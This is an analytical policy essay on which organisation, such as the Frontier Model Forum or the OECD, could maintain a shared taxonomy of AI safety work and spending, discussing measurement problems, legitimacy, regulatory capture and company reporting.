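# Who could maintain a shared taxonomy of AI safety work and spending?

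## What would a body have to do to maintain a taxonomy of AI safety work and spending?

A taxonomy of AI safety work and spending is a list of defined categories, with rules for doubtful cases, used to decide which staff, money or computing power count towards AI safety. It would cover research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because a model pursues goals that nobody intended or because someone misuses or steals it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), say they invest in such work, but each decides for itself what counts. When one company reports a higher figure than another, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether it does more safety work or uses a broader definition.

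The existing public targets for AI safety measure different things. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models how a developer should divide its computing power, or compute, cites two of them. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to superintelligence alignment, which means keeping AI systems far more capable than people to the aims their makers intend. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's pledge is a share of the compute it held at one date, while the 2024 call is for a share of research budgets, which companies set every year. "Ethical use" could also include work that superintelligence alignment leaves out, such as work on biased hiring software. Even if a company had kept the pledge, nobody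 could tell from that how close it was to spending the third that Bengio and his co-authors called for.

A vague boundary does limited harm while the figures are used only for publicity, but it would do more if companies were obliged to meet them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research, and a company under such a rule would gain directly from a generous definition of that research. Among the rules tested in Gan's model, fixing the safety share in advance has little downside when safety work does not also advance capability, but the downside changes when it does. This suggests that dual-use research, which makes a model both safer and more capable or more saleable, is the hardest work to classify and the most important to classify correctly.

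### Five tasks

The maintaining body would write the taxonomy, rule on doubtful cases and revise it. That body or another organisation would also have to collect and check the companies' figures.

Researchers have published several lists of safety research topics, but the body's definitions would need more detail. A list can explain that interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, but a finance department can't use it to decide whether to count an engineer who builds tools for both the interpretability and product teams. A usable definition has to specify a unit, such as the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year, and the base for percentages, which might be all employees, research staff only, or the research budget. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how far AI is taking over AI research,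 including researcher headcount and the distribution of compute. It groups safety with security research and separates both from capabilities research, a choice that matters because a company may employ many security engineers.

No definition covers every project, so the maintaining body would have to rule on doubtful cases. Suppose an interpretability team finds a flaw in the training process, and fixing it makes the next model cheaper to train. The body would have to decide whether the team's salaries count as safety spending, publish its decision with reasons, and apply the same ruling to other companies with similar cases. Without such rulings, each company would decide for itself and would have an incentive to count doubtful spending as safety spending.

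The body would have to get each company to fill in the same form for the same period. Companies may resist, because the split of compute between projects is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly in the form of industry-wide aggregates, and they list the distribution of compute as a promising candidate. An aggregate would show whether the industry as a whole was shifting towards safety, but it would hide the differences between companies, which most readers of a safety figure want to see. A body that collects forms in confidence would therefore still need permission to publish at least one percentage per company. Alternatively, it could do without the companies' cooperation. Chan and colleagues think third parties could start estimating headcount and compute from public sources, and the Future of Life Institute,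 a non-profit, has gathered staff counts.

Such outside estimates can expose a gross error in a return, but checking how a company separates safety from capability work is harder. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running a finished one, and estimates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Accountants can make that kind of distinction. But a safety experiment and a capability experiment can run on the same chips in the same week, and in a securities filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". To find out what an experiment was for, a checker would have to read project records and talk to the researchers, which requires either the company's consent or legal power.

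The body would have to revise the taxonomy as the field changes, which is the task most easily forgotten at the start. Training models from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, began largely as alignment research and is now a routine step in making commercial chatbots. A taxonomy written in 2018 would have counted it as safety work without much argument. The unit of measurement can also go out of date. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could lead companies to employ fewer human researchers, and they propose tracking the capital share of research spending alongside headcount. If a safety team of thirty becomes a team of ten that directs many AI agents, a count of people alone will show a fall of two thirds, even if the team does as much work as before. Each revision also makes new figures hard to compare with earlier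 ones, so the body would have to recalculate earlier years or publish old and new figures side by side for a while.

### What the definition is worth to a company

Suppose a developer has 1,000 research staff: 60 work on alignment and interpretability, 90 on training models from human feedback, 50 on filters that block misuse, 100 on security, and the other 700 on capabilities. Depending on which groups count as safety staff, the company can truthfully report any of the following:

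| What counts as safety work | Staff | Share of research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability only | 60 | 6% |
| The same, plus misuse filters | 110 | 11% |
| The same, plus security | 210 | 21% |
| The same, plus training from human feedback | 300 | 30% |

There are reasonable arguments for and against every step in the table. Misuse filters stop a model from helping to build weapons, but they also protect the company from embarrassment. Security keeps a model from thieves who could strip out its safeguards, but any company guards its property. Training from human feedback teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a better product. Counting half of those 90 people as a compromise would move the total by 4.5 percentage points, and someone would have to justify choosing half.

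The gap between 6% and 30% is 240 people. If each costs the company $500,000 a year (again an invented figure), it could close the gap by moving 240 researchers, at a total cost of $120 million a year, from capabilities to alignment, or by persuading the maintaining body to adopt the broad definition. If the Bengio group's one-third target applied to staff instead of budgets, the company would be 34 researchers short under the broad definition and 274 short under the narrow one.

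Comparisons between companies also become less reliable. A second developer, also with 1,000 research staff, might employ 150 people on alignment and interpretability and report only them. It would publish a figure of 15%, while the first publishes 30%. A ranking by published figures would put the first well ahead, even though the second has two and a half times as many people on work that nearly everyone agrees is safety research.

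### Legitimacy

Because so much depends on where the line is drawn, a maintaining body needs legitimacy as well as a sensible document. Here, legitimacy means that the companies that fill in the form and the governments, investors and researchers who rely on the results accept the body's right to decide. Political scientists studying the European Union developed a useful way of dividing legitimacy into parts.

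Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in making the rules, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve the problem. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this pair left out the process in between, and added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether that process is efficient, transparent and open to consultation, and whether someone can hold the decision-makers responsible. For a taxonomy, input legitimacy would depend on whether people outside the companies have a say in how the categories are defined; throughput legitimacy, on whether the body publishes its drafts, explains its rulings and hears appeals; and output legitimacy, on whether the taxonomy produces comparable figures.

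A candidate can do well on one of these and badly on another. A club of companies might produce comparable figures within a year and still convince nobody outside it, while a large intergovernmental forum might consult everyone and produce a text too vague to use. Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely on output because it lacked the shared identity that makes participation count as consent. A taxonomy body has no electorate, so it would presumably have to rely on a fair process and useful results. Schmidt holds that the three kinds of legitimacy affect and can reinforce one another. They can also diverge. If only companies can spare staff for a consultation, an open procedure will mostly reflect their views.

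### Expertise

The body would need both technical and measurement expertise, which few organisations combine. Technical expertise means knowing AI safety research well enough to judge what a project does, and so to notice, for example, that a "robustness" team spends most of its time making a coding assistant more reliable for paying customers. The body would also need people who can write definitions, run surveys and check returns so that the figures can be compared. They would notice if one company included contractors and another left them out, or if two companies' financial years ended in different months. Without safety researchers, a statistical office would collect consistent figures but count relabelled teams as safety work. A group of safety researchers without statisticians might argue over the categories for years and never send out a survey.

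Another drawback of technical expertise is that much of it sits inside the companies. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, policymakers who recognise their own ignorance usually turn to the people who know, and in AI those people work for firms with an interest in the answer. The article says that fast innovation, the information gap between industry and regulators, and the concentration of resources make capture more likely. All three conditions hold for a taxonomy of safety work, since often only a developer's own staff know what a project was for.

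### Capture

Capture means that a body's decisions come to serve the industry they affect rather than the public. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article argued that industry acquires regulation and that regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have identified it with the idea ever since. Stigler also proposed inferring a rule's purpose from who gains from it.

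The method works badly here because any definition of safety work will make somebody look good. In the invented example, the narrow definition favours the second developer and the broad one favours the first, so a follower of Stigler could call either definition captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, make this objection more generally, quoting the economist Roger Noll's warning that every policy creates winners, so a search for them will always succeed. They ask for evidence of three things before anyone claims capture: an account of the public interest that others could disprove, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and action by the industry that was meant to cause the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it.

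Carpenter and Moss's discussion of a famous letter shows how demanding this is. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come round to the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. The presence of company employees on a drafting committee is about equally strong evidence of capture, which makes it a good reason to look further but not proof.

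An early draft of a taxonomy might leave out training from human feedback, on the stated ground that developers would do it for commercial reasons anyway. If companies objected and the body then included it in the final text without giving a research reason, that could be stronger evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence reduces the value of a rule but leaves the public better off than with no rule, from strong capture, where the public would do better to scrap or replace it. A taxonomy that was somewhat too generous but treated every company alike would still allow comparisons. One so broad that every developer could report around 30% would be worse than no taxonomy, because it would give official approval to meaningless figures.

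Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard will miss some real cases. It also applies only to past conduct, so it cannot yet be used on the candidate bodies, none of which has maintained a taxonomy of this kind. Their exposure can be examined in advance by looking at who pays for the body, who drafts, who votes, and how much of the record outsiders can read.

The most detailed study of how such influence works in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They held 17 semi-structured interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to two current or former congressional staff, five academics and researchers, six people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four people in European and British civil society. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.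 Interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and named the ones that mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, dinners) in 13, academic capture (such as company funding that steers research) in 10, and information management (mostly withholding facts) in nine. The status of industry figures and influence over the media came up in seven each.

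Wei and colleagues count it as agenda-setting when companies determine the metrics for safety or harm prevention, and choosing what counts as safety work is the same kind of act. One of their interviewees complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated images as if it were all of AI ethics. Interviewees also said that industry could capture private standards-setting bodies, where companies can send more people and money, and one suggested that some firms might be delaying standards work on purpose. Most interviewees worried about rules that were too weak, and the equivalent in a taxonomy is a broad definition. Only three discussed the classic concern that companies would use regulation against competitors.

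The study measures expert opinion and does not show that capture has happened. Its counts record the number of conversations in which a channel came up as important, and most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the United States and caution that capture in international institutions may look quite different. Of the six candidates for maintaining the taxonomy, only the US agency falls clearly within that scope.

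In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were attempts to control the narrative, such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, and evasion or contentious readings of existing law. This is good evidence that companies attempt capture, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard it doesn't show how often they succeeded. The articles are also likely to contain a lot of lobbying because they were written around contested political events.

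For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, business comments contained less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies swamp regulators with technical material. However, citation counts cannot detect private meetings or dinners, and advocacy of that sort was the second most common channel in the interviews. These findings make written, public consultation look fairly safe for a body maintaining a taxonomy. The more worrying moments are earlier and less visible, when someone chooses the first list of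 categories and decides whom to call for advice.

### The candidates

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that names a body to maintain such a taxonomy. Chan and colleagues come closest, since they divide measurement between companies, governments and third parties, but they don't specify which government agency or third party. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, a 2025 proposal on "transformative" AI, sorts the recommendations of about 50 sources into three goals and nine subgoals. It classifies what governments and companies ought to do, not how they allocate staff and money, and it names no maintainer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommended a related task in August 2026: that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for the risks of automated AI research and on the technical capacity for verification. The case for or against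 any candidate therefore has to rest on its record in similar tasks.

Six organisations have a record worth examining. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that frontier developers set up and fund. Its *Issue Brief* on training compute already recommends how companies should count the compute used to train their models. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the HAIP reporting framework under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The framework is a voluntary questionnaire on AI risk management that includes a tick-box list of safety areas. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the joint committee through which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC write AI standards. NIST, the US standards agency, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission,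 supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links government AI institutes from several countries and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

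## Could the Frontier Model Forum define what its own members report?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), its executive director's statement to a US House subcommittee. All six are American, so no Chinese or European developer is a member, and neither is Elon Musk's xAI. A Forum taxonomy could bind at most these six companies, though others could choose to use it.

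The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and other business leagues, and has a policy against lobbying. According to its *Our mission* page, member fees fund it and a board of member representatives oversees it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one per company, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. At least four of the six work in policy or public affairs, so part of their job is to present their employer well to governments. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The hypothetical developer in the previous section would avoid $120 million a year in costs, 40 times the Forum's 2025 revenue, if it could get the broad definition of safety work adopted.

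The founders did plan a role for outsiders. On its *Our purpose* page from the founding period, the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an advisory board with diverse backgrounds "over the coming months", and it still promised a global one in a 2024 version of its mission page. The current page doesn't mention the board, which would have had no vote even if it had met.

### Does its mission cover staff and money?

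The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. Reporting on staff and spending could come under the first or the third. But the Forum focuses on large risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and a taxonomy of safety work would have to cover much more. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, and none has a title about safety staffing or spending. The closest is the 2024 brief on how to count training compute. The mandates don't rule the subject out, so whether the Forum takes it up depends on whether its members want it to.

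The Frontier Model Forum already has to judge safety effort when it admits members. Its *Membership* page requires applicants to show that they support AI safety research, including outside evaluations, and to help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The page sets no minimum for research support, so a company spending 1% of its budget on safety could qualify as easily as one spending 20%.

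The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund set up in late 2023, would create a more awkward case. If the Forum also maintained the taxonomy, it would have to decide whether a member's gift to the Forum's own fund counts as safety spending. The four founding companies paid into the fund alongside the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum took over running it after the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Members' gifts to the fund probably do count as safety spending, but someone other than the Forum should decide.

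### The definitions it has written

On 20 December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum issued two taxonomies of safety evaluations, the tests developers run to find out whether a model is dangerous. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* drew on published literature and safety experts across the Forum. It sorts evaluations by method: benchmarks, which put the same scored tasks to every model; red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker; and controlled trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. It also sorts them by objective. A maximal capability evaluation tests for the worst a model could do before its developer adds safeguards, a safeguard evaluation measures what the model can still do afterwards, and an uplift study measures how much the model helps a person do harm.

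This settled some useful points, such as when in a model's development each kind of test should happen and which changes to a model call for new tests. It left the depth and frequency of testing to later briefs. The Forum acknowledges in a footnote that the line between desirable and dangerous capabilities is sometimes unclear, as with detecting software vulnerabilities. The brief did not need to resolve this, but a taxonomy of spending would, because a team that teaches a model to find vulnerabilities may be doing defensive research, building a product, or both.

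The Frontier Model Forum consulted more widely for the biology version. A working group of internal and external biosafety experts met regularly, and the published text credits both. The text defines four domains of testing (general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of laboratory processes) and divides the hazardous knowledge into six steps, from having the idea for a weapon to amplifying the effects of an attack. The Forum also warns that new kinds of evaluation probably won't fit any of these categories.

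An appendix to the biology brief applies the method labels to 18 published documents, nine of them from member companies. This is the closest the Forum has come to ruling on cases, and it shows what would have to change before the labels could be used to report spending. Six of the 18 entries carry two labels, which is harmless in a reading list but would count the same money twice in a spending return unless there were a rule for dividing it. The appendix also gives no reasons for its labels. The general and biology taxonomies don't quite match either, even though they came out on the same day, and their overlapping terms are workable for research but not for accounting. The general one treats safeguard evaluation as an objective, while the biology one lists it both as a kind of benchmark and as an extra label that can apply in any domain.

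Both documents are labeled preliminary, and the Forum's list shows no second edition of either by July 2026, 19 months later. The Forum may have had no reason to revise them, but that leaves little evidence of how it would handle revision. Its membership rule is more encouraging. It defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so the standard rises with the field without being redrafted.

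The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys its members' frontier AI frameworks and describes what the frameworks have in common. A frontier AI framework is a company's own policy on the most extreme risks, including the point at which it would restrict or stop work on a model. All six members had one by June 2025. The Forum invited comments by email on the finished report.

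The Forum proposed common names for two kinds of threshold. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could allow extreme harm if the developer added no further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then decides whether the developer can go ahead once the safeguards are in place. The members' own frameworks used other words for the first kind, and they also disagreed about what to compare a model's risk with:

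| Member | Its name for the capability threshold | What it compares the risk with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Other public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | Capability Threshold | A fixed 2023 baseline, at the first assessment |
| Google | Critical Capability Level | Can take account of other widely available models |
| Meta | Capabilities essential to a threat scenario | What existing tools and other models already allow |
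| Microsoft | Capability Threshold | Currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI | Capability Threshold | Can adjust if a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards |

None of the six had adopted the Forum's term, and the report cites no member that changed its wording to match the Forum's. The members had written their frameworks first, and the Forum then chose a vocabulary broad enough to cover them all. It fairly set out the arguments that a fixed baseline may handicap a careful company if others are careless, and that a moving one allows risk to rise in small steps, but it didn't choose between them. A body that maintained a taxonomy of spending would have to settle such questions.

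The Forum reported an emerging "consensus" on three risk domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that act against human intentions or improve themselves. But it found only that every member covered at least two of the three, so the list could include a domain that some members left out. If the Forum defined safety work in the same way, each company could get its favourite category included, and the invented developer's total would drift from 6% towards 30% without anyone acting in bad faith.

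### Would rivals hand over the figures?

The better evidence for the Forum is that its members already share confidential information through it. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement, and all six are parties to it. The agreement covers model vulnerabilities, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. In February 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged material in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Forum had set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the material confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

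That is a real achievement among companies that compete this hard, and the same arrangements might work for confidential reports on staff and compute. In a March 2025 brief on biology evaluations, the Forum divided results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those for the developer alone. Spending reports could use a similar split, with each company's percentage made public and its project list kept confidential.

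But the progress update is the Forum's own account and gives no count of the items shared and no breakdown by company, so an outsider can't tell whether all six companies contribute or two supply most of the items. Safety staffing and spending are not among the three categories. The incentives also differ, because a company that shares a jailbreak loses little and can expect to receive one in return, whereas a company that reports a low safety share may look worse than its rivals. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) cautions against treating information sharing and incident reporting as one thing, because they serve different purposes. Reporting safety spending is more like incident reporting, since the readers would be outsiders trying to judge the company. Antitrust law may be a further obstacle. Meserole asked Congress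 for clearer guidance on what security information competitors may share, and research budgets are closer than jailbreaks to what antitrust authorities usually worry about.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The case for the Forum is that its members employ many of the people who know what a safety project is for, and that it works quickly, having published two taxonomies within 14 months of naming its director. The companies whose figures matter most to readers would also be more likely to adopt a taxonomy they had written themselves. However, those companies would be choosing the measure that others use to judge them, and nobody outside the Forum would have a vote.

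Other industries have tried something similar, and researchers have studied the chemical industry's attempt more closely than most. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, chemical companies faced heavy public distrust. The US trade association responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members had to sign up, but in its first decade the programme required no outside audits and had no serious penalty for companies that ignored the codes.

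*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced pollution. It followed roughly 3,600 US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity and compared each plant's pollution with the level expected for its size and sector. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of sanctions, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

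Companies chose whether to belong, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that also affected their pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this with a sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%.

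A plausible explanation for the split is that an explosion harms the company that suffers it, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, self-regulation works when companies already have reason to do what it requires. Companies have reason to share jailbreaks, but only those that would look good under a strict definition of safety spending, like the second developer in the previous section, have reason to adopt one.

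The comparison with AI is loose, because Responsible Care set standards for companies' conduct, while a taxonomy would only standardize how they count safety work and spending. But in one respect, the Forum members' figures would be harder to check. Researchers could show that the chemical companies were falling short because the government, not the trade association, decided which releases went on the register. No such register exists for AI safety spending, so if the Forum wrote the only definition in use, outsiders who suspected it was too generous would have no other figures to check it against.

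### Sanctions, and a possible replacement

Three of the Forum's members seem to want something stronger. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

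*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan by 李, adds that the new authority would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. If those promises include shares of compute, like OpenAI's 2023 pledge, the authority could come close to setting a taxonomy of spending. The article also reports that the founders don't expect the first assessments to include Meta, and that someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that new bodies like this solve much. If the authority opens, the Forum may lose the most natural part of this job to an organisation backed by three of its six members.

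The companies' model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, which can fine and expel its members. FINRA is also protected against the objection to the Forum in two ways. Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from within it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most changes to its rules. A version without government oversight would lack the second protection. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the success of a FINRA-style regulator for AI will depend on its design.

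### Safeguards that could answer the objection

Outside members would help only if they could vote. The Forum has consulted external biosafety experts, but the companies decided what to do with the advice. A committee on the taxonomy could give half its seats to safety researchers, statisticians and investors with no financial tie to a member company, and require a majority of that half to approve any category. The lapsed advisory board is a reason to write this into the bylaws before the work begins. Mixed funding would also help, because a body that depends on fees from six companies can't easily offend one of them. The charities that paid into the AI Safety Fund set a precedent for this, and a small secretariat wouldn't need much money.

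Publishing dissents would be easier. The 2025 report on thresholds already sets out each member's position by name, and the Forum could do the same for every doubtful category, including the reasons and any objections from outside members. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that industry pushed a policy away from the public interest, and any such evidence would appear in this record. The Forum could also publish the parts of each total. If the invented developer had to list each group of staff in its broad total separately, readers could decide for themselves which groups to count, and the company would gain much less from winning the argument over the headline figure. This detail would also give rivals a clearer view of the company's research priorities, so members might resist.

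Someone independent would still have to check what members report. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Once inside a company, these auditors could also be asked to check a sample of its project records, though they would be using the Forum's definition.

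The remaining safeguard is an external veto, the only one that would stop the members from adopting a definition that suits them. A public body could reject the Forum's draft or any later change, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject FINRA's rules. It would need enough technical expertise to recognise an overly broad category, and it would have to be willing to refuse the companies that know most about the subject. The Forum could still do the drafting, which its record suggests it does quickly and competently, but the public body would have the final say on what counts.

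## Could the OECD get comparable figures from its Hiroshima AI Process reports?

A public body with the final say on what counts as safety work would also need companies to send it their figures. The OECD already persuades several frontier developers to fill in the same form, the HAIP reporting framework, which has a section on research and investment in AI safety. It also has decades of experience in defining research spending so that statisticians can compare countries. It has not yet applied that experience to the form, where companies describe their safety work but do not report how much of it they do.

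### How the OECD came to run the questionnaire

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit. By December their digital ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. One of its 11 actions is to prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks and investment in reducing them, so a question about safety spending would fit the code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the ministers promised to develop ways of monitoring how companies apply the code. A G7 working group then asked the OECD to find a method, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary on the UK government's website.

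The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched version 1 on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it. IT Edge News' *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

Organisations answer the questions online, which takes about three to four hours according to the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*. The OECD then publishes each report in full on its website under the organisation's name. It accepts reports at any time and invites organisations to update them every year. Reports received by 1 September 2026 will go into its next analysis, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page.

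The OECD states on its *Browse Reports* page that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. This does little harm in a library of good practice, because readers can learn from an unaudited description of a testing programme. It would matter a great deal for numbers. If a developer reported 300 safety researchers when it had 60, the OECD would publish the figure unchanged.

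Because the OECD publishes submissions in full online, it also tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information. A developer therefore can't use the form to privately share its project list or how it divides its computing power. To collect this information in confidence, the OECD would need a separate channel with rules on who may read what.

### What three developers wrote in 2025

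Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* consisted mostly of open questions. In section 6, companies had to explain how they advanced research and investment in a list of subjects, from security and safety to fairness and interpretability. Another question covered their projects, collaborations and investments in research that supports AI safety. The OECD didn't define safety in either question or request a sum, a headcount or a reporting year.

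OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it invests heavily in internal research on deploying frontier models safely. It described its red-teaming, its work on interpretability and bias, and its grants to outside researchers, but gave no amount for any of them. In response to the question on safety research projects, it only referred readers to answer 5b, which is about watermarks and other ways of showing where an image or a recording came from. The only sum given there is for a $2 million AI education fund that OpenAI set up with Microsoft. The reference may well be a mistake, since OpenAI had correctly given the same one for the previous question, but nobody at the OECD had the job of querying it.

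In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, Google cited more than 300 papers on "responsible AI" and its support for the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, but it too gave no total for safety research. A few answers later, it reported committing $120 million to AI education and training and launching a $25 million call for projects that use AI for the UN's development goals. So Google has no general objection to including dollar figures in a HAIP report.

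Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all four questions in section 6, and most of the other questions, by referring readers to the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. This is a little odd, because *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's site about Anthropic's approach to transparency, says that fragmented reporting stops people from comparing companies, and welcomes the OECD's standard structure as a start on the problem.

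Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Anthropic's submission at 10 pages, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. These lengths reflect how much each company chose to write on the form rather than leave on its own website. A reader could not use the answers on safety research to rank OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by safety effort, or even to work out a minimum figure for any of them.

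### The tick-boxes in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the announcement by the OECD (2026), the aim was a simpler and more structured form that smaller companies could manage. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the section on research and investment now opens with question 28, which offers tick-boxes for eight areas:

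- security
- safety
- data quality and representativeness
- information integrity
- system performance and outcomes
- explainability or interpretability
- transparency
- robustness or reliability

An organisation can also tick "other" or "not applicable". It then describes its main initiatives in a text box, and the OECD suggests examples such as dedicated safety teams, research funding and open-source safety tools. Neither part has a field for an amount of money. The form has a space for "metrics" under the boxes, but the instructions limit it to tools and metrics that are in an OECD catalogue or that the organisation wants to add to it. The OECD defines red-teaming and AI agents in notes to the form, but does not define "safety".

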